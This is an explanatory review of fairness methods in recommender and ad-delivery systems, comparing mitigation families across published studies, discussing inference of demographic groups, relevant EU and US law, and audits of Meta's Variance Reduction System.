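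The distribution-matching penalty from Kamishima's group made women's and men's scores more alike but widened the gap in error between them. When the groups were defined by age, the same penalty reduced both the dependence of scores on age (from 0.084 to 0.018) and the error gap (from 0.039 to 0.031). In both cases, it shifted relative accuracy towards the majority. This widened the gender gap because men already had the smaller error, and narrowed the age gap because the minority had the smaller error. The shift may occur because the method trains separate embeddings for each group, which leaves the smaller group with less data. On Last.fm, however, relative accuracy shifted towards the minority.

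Resampling narrowed the quality gap without helping women. Men are 72% of the users, so if $m$ and $w$ are men's and women's average NDCG, the figures before resampling give

$$0.72\,m + 0.28\,w = 0.140, \qquad m - w = 0.038$$

Men's NDCG was therefore about 0.151 and women's about 0.113. After resampling, the same calculation gives 0.142 for men and 0.112 for women. Nearly all of the improvement in measured fairness came from the drop in men's NDCG.

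Li and colleagues' re-ranking did better by this test. Women's NDCG rose from about 0.109 to 0.112, while men's fell from 0.129 to 0.127. Its effect on score dependence is harder to trust, because all four re-ranked models ended at exactly 0.006 for both gender and age. The re-ranker makes a yes-or-no choice about each item, so the figure probably reflects the change from scores to choices.

On Last.fm, all ten untreated ranking models gave the minority gender better recommendations than the majority, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. However, the dataset has only 268 users, and all ten models were tested on the same people, so this is much weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be.

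FairGo and antidote data also made large gains on Last.fm, but mostly by bringing unusually poor models up to the ordinary level. FairGo reduced prediction error from 1.609 to 1.283 and the gender gap from 0.151 to 0.038, and antidote data had a similar effect. The other untreated models had errors between 1.145 and 1.255 and gender gaps below 0.05.

Boratto and colleagues declined to say which method was best because the base models differed. Several methods needed so much computing power that the team could not use a larger Last.fm dataset.

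### Newer comparisons

FairDiverse is a toolkit that runs 28 methods for fairness and diversity in search and recommendation. Xu and colleagues published results for item groups, using Steam game categories as the groups and each method's default settings. For lists of ten, the eight training-time methods without a language model had Gini coefficients of exposure between 0.67 and 0.75, while the nine re-rankers had coefficients between 0.14 and 0.53. All but two of the re-rankers kept at least 95% of the original NDCG.

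Xu and colleagues conclude that re-ranking was fairer than the training-time methods, but they ran the training-time methods on Bayesian personalised ranking and the re-rankers on a deep form of matrix factorisation. The published tables omit both models' results without any fairness method, so readers can't tell how much of the difference already existed between the models.

The re-rankers all worked on the same lists, so the comparison among them is sounder:

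| Re-ranker | NDCG kept | Gini coefficient of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CP-Fair | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| RAIF | 98.8% | 0.33 |
| P-MMF | 96.9% | 0.28 |
| Welf | 96.7% | 0.26 |
| Min-regularizer | 92.7% | 0.14 |

The other four re-rankers were each less accurate and less fair than at least one of these five, so an engineer would have no reason to choose them at these settings. Among the five, similar gains in fairness bring larger losses in accuracy as the rankings become fairer. Moving from CP-Fair to RAIF lowers the Gini coefficient by 0.11 and NDCG by one percentage point. Moving from Welf to min-regularizer lowers the Gini coefficient by a similar amount but lowers NDCG by four points.

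On the user side, *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* compares methods more evenly. All of them use LightGCN as the base model, and the results are averages over ten runs. The figures below are for MovieLens, with lists of ten films. The last two columns are Jensen-Shannon divergences between women's and men's recommendations, which are 0 when the two groups see each film equally often.

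| Method | NDCG | Difference in all recommendations | Difference in correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0.292 | 0.361 |
| Yao and Huang's penalties | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.305 |
| Bose and Hamilton's adversary | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.269 |
| FairGo's adversary | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.338 |
| Fake clicks (Chen, Hong and colleagues) | 0.187 | 0.264 | 0.344 |
| FairCoRe | 0.214 | 0.123 | 0.198 |
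| FairDDA | 0.214 | 0.118 | 0.183 |

FairCoRe is the closest to a counterfactual method. It builds one version of each user's embedding with the true attribute and one with the attribute changed, then learns an embedding that does not depend on which value was used. FairDDA removes interactions that seem to reveal gender and penalises any remaining dependence on gender.

The two adversarial methods differ more from each other than the better one differs from the penalties. According to the two teams' own papers, FairGo hid gender about as well as Bose and Hamilton's filters and lost less accuracy, but in the side-by-side test it loses more accuracy and barely changes the recommendation lists.

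This ranking may reflect who ran the test. The researchers invented FairDDA, which came first, and one of them appears to have worked on FairCoRe, which came second. Developers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than their rivals'. The comparison also doesn't measure the gap in recommendation quality between women and men, so FairDDA's lists could be similar for both and still suit men better. Both divergences also count every difference in taste as unfairness.

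Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, compared a training penalty with re-ranking on the same four base models and three datasets. They treated the most active 5% of users as the advantaged group. Their own method, the training penalty In-UCDS, matches each less active user with similar active users and penalises differences between their embeddings. It raised overall NDCG in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The re-ranking method of Li and colleagues lowered NDCG for the advantaged group in all twelve and raised it for the less active users in nine.

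A method's inventors ran this test too, repeating their earlier experiments, and some of the printed figures cannot be right. For one untreated model on MovieLens, the overall NDCG is given as 0.4415, which is lower than both groups' averages (0.6023 and 0.4462), but an overall average must lie between the two.

Tests of language-model recommenders often compare similar methods. *FAIDER* (2026) describes a method that builds fairness into the choice of each item, while FACTER repairs the prompt. Across two datasets and two language models, the FAIDER method reduced a measure of counterfactual disparity by 20% to 45% compared with FACTER. Its NDCG stayed close to that of the untreated model.

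None of these tests compares all four families on the same base model. The 2022 reproduction had no counterfactual method, the published FairDiverse results include neither adversarial nor counterfactual methods, and the LightGCN comparison leaves out re-ranking. Re-ranking therefore still hasn't been compared fairly with adversarial training or counterfactual methods, and no independent team seems to have tested a counterfactual method against the other families.

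### Fairness and average quality

We can expect a trade-off between fairness and accuracy because ordinary training already minimizes error on the training data. Adding a fairness condition can only raise that error or leave it unchanged. On new data, however, the condition may correct a mistake that ordinary training made, so fairness and quality can both improve.

Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) found clear cases of this in *Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering*. They retested their method, which adds interactions for the worse-served group, with nine graph-based recommenders and five datasets. The original study covered only three recommenders and two datasets.

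For the SGL recommender on MovieLens, overall NDCG rose from 12.51% to 13.01% and the gender gap shrank from 1.78 percentage points to 0.03. If men were the better-served group, as in the 2022 tests, then by these figures men's NDCG stayed at about 13.0% while women's rose from 11.2% to 13.0%.

In the same study, a recommender called AutoCF is an extreme example of the opposite. Its gender gap on MovieLens fell from 0.77 points to 0.01 because its recommendations became almost useless to both groups, with NDCG falling from 7.14% to 0.04%.

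The method also did harm where there was little unfairness to correct. On a small dataset of visits to places in New York, the gender gap grew for at least seven of the nine recommenders. LightGCN's gap, for example, rose from 0.10 points to 0.23. The researchers suggest that in a small dataset, the pattern of unfairness in the interactions that guide the additions may differ from the pattern in the test data.

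Average quality can also rise while one group's recommendations get worse. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, In-UCDS raised overall NDCG for one neural recommender on MovieLens from 0.541 to 0.574, but the most active users' NDCG fell from 0.611 to 0.546, below that of the other users. The most active users are only 5% of the total, so their loss hardly affects the average, but it might matter to a service that depends on them.

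Readers can't fill the gaps in these comparisons by combining figures from separate papers, because the same model can score differently in each. With lists of ten on MovieLens 1M, LightGCN without a fairness method had an NDCG of 0.125 in the 2024 study and 0.202 in the comparison with FairDDA, probably because the teams prepared and split the data differently. The difference between these scores is several times larger than the effect of most fairness methods on NDCG.

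### One fairness measure and another

A method tends to improve the measure it was built for. The neighbour penalty in the 2022 reproduction gives each user a mix of female and male neighbours. The original paper measured whether it led to women and men being recommended a chosen film genre equally often. In the reproduction's tests on MovieLens, the penalty more than tripled score dependence and slightly widened the quality gap. These results don't contradict the original paper because it used a different measure.

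Equal treatment of groups can also hide very unequal treatment of individuals. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as recommenders and applied the same measures to groups and to individual users. On MovieLens, it divided 620 test users into 12 groups by gender, age and whether they worked. For the model GLM-4-9B, the Gini coefficient of NDCG was 0.130 between groups and 0.705 between individuals.

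Much of the Gini coefficient for individual users comes from those whose lists contained no suitable film. The model placed at least one suitable film in the lists of 37.7% of users, so the other 62.3% had an NDCG of zero. Even if the 37.7% had all received equally good lists, the Gini coefficient would still have been 0.623. Each group had a similar proportion of users with no suitable film, so the group averages were close.

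None of the individual fairness measures in the study consistently ranked the models in the same order as the group fairness measures, so a developer who wants both kinds of fairness has to measure both.

Item-side fairness also depends on the unit being measured. *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation* (Nguyen, 2025) examined systems that recommend several products together. It found that exposure was distributed differently among bundles than among the products inside them, so equalising exposure at one level need not equalise it at the other.

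Comparisons are also harder because different tests go by the same name. A test of "counterfactual" fairness may compare the lists from two prompts or, as with Cui and colleagues, measure how well a classifier can guess a user's group. Ma and colleagues sort tests of language-model recommenders into four types, by whether they concern group attributes, users' preferences, a particular use such as job recommendation, or exposure of items. A good result on one type is little evidence of how a recommender will do on the others.

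Choosing among measures requires a judgement about which harm matters most. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not state that judgement. For example, many papers assume that rarely recommending niche films is unfair, without evidence that anyone outside computer science considers it unfair.

### Users and items

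Giving neglected items more exposure usually means showing some users items they like less. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, worked out when this makes recommendations much worse for users and when it doesn't make them worse at all.

In their model, a platform recommends one item to each user. Let $w_{ij}$ be the value to user $i$ of seeing item $j$, and assume that the item's provider gains the same amount. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the probability that the platform shows item $j$ to user $i$, the outcomes for users and items are

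$$U_i = \frac{\sum_j \rho_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\max_j w_{ij}} \qquad I_j = \frac{\sum_i \rho_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_i w_{ij}}$$

$U_i$ is 1 if user $i$ always sees their favourite item, and $I_j$ is 1 if every user sees item $j$. The platform makes the worst-off user's outcome as good as possible while giving the worst-off item at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the best outcome it could have. The *price of item fairness* is the proportion by which the worst-off user's outcome falls when $\gamma$ is 1.

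Suppose there are two films, and every user values their favourite at 0.9 and the other film at 0.1. If everyone prefers film A, treating the films equally means showing each to half of the users, or to each user half of the time. A user's outcome is then

$$U = \frac{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.1}{0.9} = 0.56$$

so the price is 44%. If half of the users prefer film B, the platform can show everyone their favourite and treat the films equally at the same time, and the price is zero.

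Now suppose that 10% of users prefer film B. They always see it, and the others see film A with probability $\rho$. The films' outcomes are

$$I_A = \frac{0.81\,\rho}{0.82} \qquad I_B = \frac{0.09 + 0.09\,(1-\rho)}{0.18}$$

These are equal when $\rho$ is about 0.67, which gives users who prefer film A an outcome of 0.71.

| Share of users who prefer film B | Price of item fairness |
|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
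| 10% | 29% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 0% |

Greenwood and colleagues proved, for any number of items, that when users divide into two groups with exactly opposite preferences, they lose less from item fairness the closer the groups are in size. They advise platforms to apply an item-fairness condition to all users together rather than to each market segment separately, because users within a segment tend to have similar tastes. In the example with two films, only the majority loses, since users with the rarer taste always get their favourite.

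New users can fare much worse. A platform that knows nothing about someone may assume that their preferences are the average of everyone else's. For example, half of the known users might value three films at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, and the other half at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9. If the platform has to show the second film to some users, a known user who gets it instead of their favourite loses 0.8. A newcomer appears to value the films at 0.475, 0.1 and 0.475, and so to lose only 0.375. The platform therefore has more reason to show newcomers the film that nobody much likes.

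A newcomer who gets that film receives 11% of the value of their favourite. Without the item-fairness condition, a random choice between the two popular films would have given them 53% on average. Greenwood and colleagues proved that misjudging newcomers reduces the worst-off user's outcome by at most half without the condition, but that the loss can get arbitrarily close to 100% with it. Such a large loss is possible even though the platform is trying to help the worst-off user, because it misjudges who that is.

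The researchers then built a recommender for computer science preprints to see how large these effects are in practice. They treated 20,512 authors as users and 14,307 papers from 2020 as items, and estimated each paper's value to an author by comparing its text with the author's earlier work. Each trial used 200 papers and, in the main test, 500 authors.

On average, users lost little until $\gamma$ passed about 0.9, after which their losses rose steeply. Losses were larger among authors with similar interests, as the theory predicts. The harm described in the second theorem did not appear. When the researchers pretended to know nothing about 10% of the authors, the worst-off user's outcome was already so poor that the item-fairness condition hardly made it worse.

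The small loss at moderate levels of fairness is encouraging for developers. But the study relied on text similarity, which is only a rough guide to what someone wants to read, and it recommended one item at a time, while real services show several. It also measured fairness to the worst-off individual, so it is not direct evidence about women, older users or any other social group.

### The families side by side

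The table splits re-balancing in two because changing the training data and changing the finished list have different drawbacks. Individual methods sometimes differ from the rest of their family. For instance, FairGo's filters can be added to a trained recommender, and the method that adds interactions for the worse-served group doesn't change the trained model.

| | What it changes | Group labels in training? | Group labels in use? | New training needed? | What it can guarantee | Typical failure |
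|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the data | Training examples or their weights | Yes | No | Yes | Each group's share of the training data | The gap narrows only because the larger group does worse |
| Re-ranking | The finished list | No | Usually | No | A share of places or exposure, if there are enough candidates | The model's shortlist has too few good candidates |
| Fairness penalty | The training objective | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing exact on new data | Levelling down, or fairness on the training data only |
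| Adversarial training | The embeddings | Yes | No | Usually | Independence, but only with a perfect adversary | A new classifier can still detect the group, or useful information about taste is lost |
| Counterfactual methods | Data, embeddings or scores | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | The same recommendations in another group, if the causal model is right | The causal model is wrong and the data cannot reveal it |

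## What can be done when users' groups are unknown or may not be recorded?

All the families of methods compared above need to know people's groups at some stage, but many services do not have this information. Rampisela and colleagues note that attributes such as race and age are often unavailable because of privacy or incomplete data. Leaving these attributes out does not make a recommender fair, and without them the service cannot measure the gap between groups.

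The people without labels may also differ from the rest. Google's advertising system sorts users into male, female and unknown. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown* that people with little online activity, which is associated with low socioeconomic status, are more likely to be classed as unknown. Non-binary people are also more likely to be classed this way. A fairness test that drops unknown users can therefore miss some of the people it is meant to protect.

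### What the law allows

EU law restricts the use of some group attributes much more than others. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies from processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It does not cover gender or age. Companies cannot avoid the rule by guessing ethnicity from a surname, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 covers data that reveal such facts indirectly.

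The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception in Article 10(5) that let providers of high-risk systems process these special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The processing had to be strictly necessary, and the exception applied only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. Providers had to restrict access to the data and delete them after correcting the bias. The Act's high-risk list included systems for placing targeted job advertisements, but not ordinary film or music recommenders.

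The Digital Services Act regulates recommenders more directly. It requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling, and must assess whether their systems threaten fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The Act does not prescribe a measure of fairness, and a platform may have to assess the risk of racial discrimination without any data on race.

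In the United States, the dispute is over *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without good justification. Liability for disparate impact gives companies a reason to measure gaps between groups. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states, responds that the president and federal agencies "cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress" and that states and private litigants can still enforce these protections. It recommends data collection as one way for organisations to check that they treat people fairly. Companies therefore face less federal pressure than before, but they still face legal risk.

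### Guessing groups from names and addresses

A service that cannot ask people for their group can try to infer it. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) gives examples. LinkedIn infers age from graduation dates and gender from first names. Airbnb has people judge users' perceived race from names and photos to measure discrimination.

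A common method for race in the United States is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their zip code:

$$P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname, zip code}) \;\propto\; P(\text{race}\mid\text{surname})\times P(\text{zip code}\mid\text{race})$$

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in a certain zip code. For someone with that surname and zip code, the odds of being Black rather than White are 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, a probability of 67%. A service that assigns a label whenever the probability exceeds 50% will label all such people as Black and mislabel about a third of them.

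Such errors mix the groups, which usually makes the gap between them look smaller. Suppose a service has 900 majority users with an average NDCG of 0.25 and 100 minority users with an average of 0.20. Its labelling method correctly labels 80% of the minority users and mislabels 10% of the majority users as minority.

| Label | Actual majority users | Actual minority users | Average NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
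| Majority | 810 | 20 | 0.249 |
| Minority | 90 | 80 | 0.226 |

The method labels 89% of users correctly, yet the measured gap is only 0.022 when the true gap is 0.05. If $p$ is the share of people labelled "minority" who really are, and $q$ is the same share for the majority, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (p + q - 1)\times\text{true gap}$$

Here $p$ is 0.47 and $q$ is 0.98, so the measured gap is 45% of the true one. With 500 people in each group and the same error rates, it would be 71%. The measured gap understates the true one more when the minority group is small, because even a low error rate among the majority produces many false minority labels.

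If the error rates are known, an analyst can divide the measured gap by 0.45 to recover the true one. Estimating those rates requires a sample of people whose groups are known, and the division also multiplies chance variation by 2.2. The correction assumes that, within each group, mislabelled people get recommendations as good as everyone else's. This may be false if, for instance, minority users in mostly White areas are harder to identify as such and also have more mainstream tastes. According to Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, a study of Uber users by Rieke and co-authors found that inferred race could make disparities look smaller or larger than they were, but could still help to show which group was worse off.

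Imana, Korolova and Heidemann developed a correction for audits of online advertising, where an outsider sees only totals, not individual recipients. In simulations, analysis with uncorrected group labels missed real differences in delivery when the sample was small or the difference was slight, but the corrected analysis detected them.

Wrong labels do more damage when a system acts on them. If the people in the table were job candidates, a re-ranker might reserve three places for randomly chosen candidates labelled "minority". On average, only 1.4 of those places would go to actual minority candidates.

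### Training for the worst-served users

Another approach is to ignore groups and train the model for whichever users it serves worst. *Distributionally robust optimisation* does this by minimising the worst average error that any moderate re-weighting of the users could produce:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q:\,D(q,\,p)\,\le\,\eta}\;\sum_u q_u\,\ell_u(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell_u$ is the error for user $u$, and $p$ gives every user equal weight. The alternative weights $q$ may differ from $p$ by at most $\eta$ under some distance measure $D$. *Debiasing Sequential Recommenders through Distributionally Robust Optimization over System Exposure* (2023) uses an objective of this form to correct for exposure bias. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) credits Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) with using such an objective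 to protect groups that nobody has identified.

In a simple version, the engineer chooses a share $\alpha$ of users, and training minimises the average error of the worst-served $\alpha$:

1. Compute every user's error under the current model.
2. Put all the weight on the share $\alpha$ with the largest errors.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted error, and return to step 1.

For the film that ninety people rate 4 and ten rate 2, the results are as follows.

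| Share of users that training considers | Prediction | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| Worst-served 50% | 3.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Worst-served 20% or fewer | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a small enough $\alpha$, the model reaches the same prediction as it did with equal group weights, without anyone's group label.

A large error does not always indicate a neglected taste. Suppose that 95 people rate a film 4 stars and five give it 1 star by accident. Ordinary training predicts 3.85. Training for the worst-served 5% predicts 2.5, which raises the squared error for the 95 from 0.02 to 2.25 and helps nobody. Shared accounts and fake reviews could have a similar effect. Rampisela and colleagues argue that unequal quality between individuals is not always unfair, because some users have very few interactions or very specific tastes.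 An engineer can test whether the users given the most weight get better recommendations on held-back data. If only their training error falls, the model is probably fitting noise.

*On the Fairness of Randomized Trials* lists three further weaknesses. The re-weighting makes training noisier, the result depends on the choice of distance measure, and the method is often equivalent to ordinary training.

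Even when it works, this method may leave a gap between social groups. In the test of language models described earlier, over 60% of users received no suitable film, and the proportion was similar in every demographic group. Helping the worst-served users there would help people from all the groups, but it would have no particular effect on the gaps between them. A service that has group labels for some of its users may be able to do better. *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes* (2024) applies distributionally robust optimisation to that case.

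### Why Meta built its Variance Reduction System

The best-documented attempt to correct a live system using inferred group labels is Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts who sees certain advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

In March 2019, Facebook settled a lawsuit by civil rights groups. It agreed to limit advertisers' targeting options for housing, job and credit ads, and to limit its algorithm's use of gender and race. ProPublica, working with researchers at Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn, then tested the new arrangements and found more examples of biased delivery.

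The US housing department had meanwhile brought its own case under the Fair Housing Act. That case ended in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta. The company denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. It also agreed to build VRS and, for housing advertisements, stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. The settlement covered only housing, but Meta extended VRS to job and credit advertisements in 2023.

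### How VRS estimates race and adjusts delivery

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system works. For each advertisement, it compares two distributions. The *eligible ratio* $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the advertisements that people in the target audience saw on Meta in the past 30 days. The *delivery ratio* $d_g$ is the group's share of the times this particular advertisement appeared. Meta calls the difference "variance", although it is unrelated to variance in statistics:

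$$\text{Variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|e_g - d_g\right|$$

Suppose the eligible ratios are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, and the delivery ratios are 30%, 20%, 42% and 8%. The variance is (0.10 + 0 + 0.08 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.10, so a tenth of the showings would have to go to different groups to match the eligible ratios.

Meta takes gender from users' profiles and leaves out people whose gender it does not know. It estimates race with BISG, using a 50% threshold, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Errors in the race estimates may make the measured variance by race smaller than the true figure, just as labelling errors shrank the quality gap in the earlier example.

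When the variance is too high, VRS changes the advertiser's bid in the auction for each viewer's attention. An advertisement's total value is

$$\text{Total value} = \text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

where the action rate is the estimated probability that the viewer will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. With a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02, the total value is 0.12, which loses to a rival at 0.15. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.5, the value rises to 0.17 and the advertisement wins.

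The part of VRS that picks the direction of the adjustment uses the latest variance figures and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but does not receive the viewer's race or gender. Presumably this works because the embedding reveals something about the viewer's group, which is the information that adversarial training tries to remove.

### What the compliance reports found

The settlement set targets for *coverage*, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is below a threshold. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for January to April 2024. Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, a consultancy, as the independent reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent.

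| Variance | Shown at least 300 times: target → result | Shown over 1,000 times: target → result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 90.2% → 94.2% | 91.7% → 95.5% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 78.3% → 84.2% | 84.5% → 87.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% → 81.4% | 81.0% → 82.9% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% → 59.5% | 61.0% → 64.3% |

Meta met every target, although in three of the four comparisons the margin was narrower for race than for gender. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they used totals that Meta had supplied, which makes the match weaker confirmation. Guidehouse also ran the calculation on synthetic data and found that the results for race were sensitive to the 50% threshold, but it accepted the threshold as standard practice. A fault had made some audience samples too small in early January, and Meta had left some advertisements out of the count,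 but Guidehouse concluded that neither problem affected compliance.

### What an outside audit found

Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running each advertisement twice, for a day and with a budget of $20 each time. They labelled one copy as a housing advertisement, which switches VRS on, and left the other unlabelled. The advertisements were actually for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and gender.

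Across 36 pairs, VRS reduced variance by race, which was above 10% in all 18 race comparisons without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery of the advertisements with VRS as their baseline. This would normally favour VRS, because it assumes that the system meets its target on average. But the researchers estimated how many people from each group on their lists had Meta accounts. Those shares were within one percentage point of the baseline, so the result is probably sound.

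With VRS, the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six tests of the hair-product advertisement, both groups being compared saw less of it, a case of levelling down. Each pair of copies used two separate audiences to stop the copies from competing with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers may explain some of the variation.

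VRS also appeared to affect job and credit advertisements much less than housing ones. Black users made up 60–65% of the hair-product advertisement's audience without VRS, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 43–44% when they labelled it as housing. The test used only one product and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied the system more weakly where no settlement required it.

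Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement. Variance counts showings rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly equal. Coverage gives every advertisement the same weight, however many people see it. In a sample of political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while exempting the advertisements that account for most showings. The researchers have no evidence that it did so.

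*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a critique for Upturn that draws on this audit, adds that VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits such as race and gender. It also argues that a fairness target should not depend on past delivery the way the eligible ratio does.

The settlement's term was four years, and the Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. A paper by Corpus and Koenecke, which appeared at a conference that week in June 2026, describes VRS as still in use. Unless the parties agreed to an extension, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system or report on it, and there appears to be no public statement about whether Meta has kept using it.

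### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative to VRS. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Fairer delivery therefore doesn't have to cost as much as it does with VRS.

The method needs group labels, which the researchers got from voter records but most advertisers don't have. Choosing a gender in Meta's targeting menu would not work for the advertisements that matter most because, according to Meta's *Ads and Commerce* documentation, its settings for these categories change the selection to all genders. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets itself, using the labels it already infers for VRS.

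Corpus and Koenecke adapted the idea for people with no label. They worked with a US state agency that was using Google ads to promote help for small businesses and wanted to reach women and men equally. Google does not let advertisers target users of unknown gender alone, so the researchers alternated between two pairs of campaigns, one that grouped these users with men and one that grouped them with women. The table gives men's share among users with a gender label, for a campaign that sought the most clicks and another that sought the most visitors who went on to use the agency's website.

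| Who each campaign targeted | Clicks: men's share of spending | Clicks: men's share of showings | Website use: men's share of showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 56.3% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 49.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Including unknown users cost less per showing than targeting one gender alone, but more than targeting everyone. Corpus and Koenecke consider it a useful compromise, but it barely changed who saw the advertisements. In the campaign for clicks, men's share of showings fell by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Targeting one gender alone had a larger effect, but in the website campaign it turned a slight lean towards women into a larger one towards men. The original campaigns ran from April to November and the new ones in January and February, so some of the differences may be seasonal.
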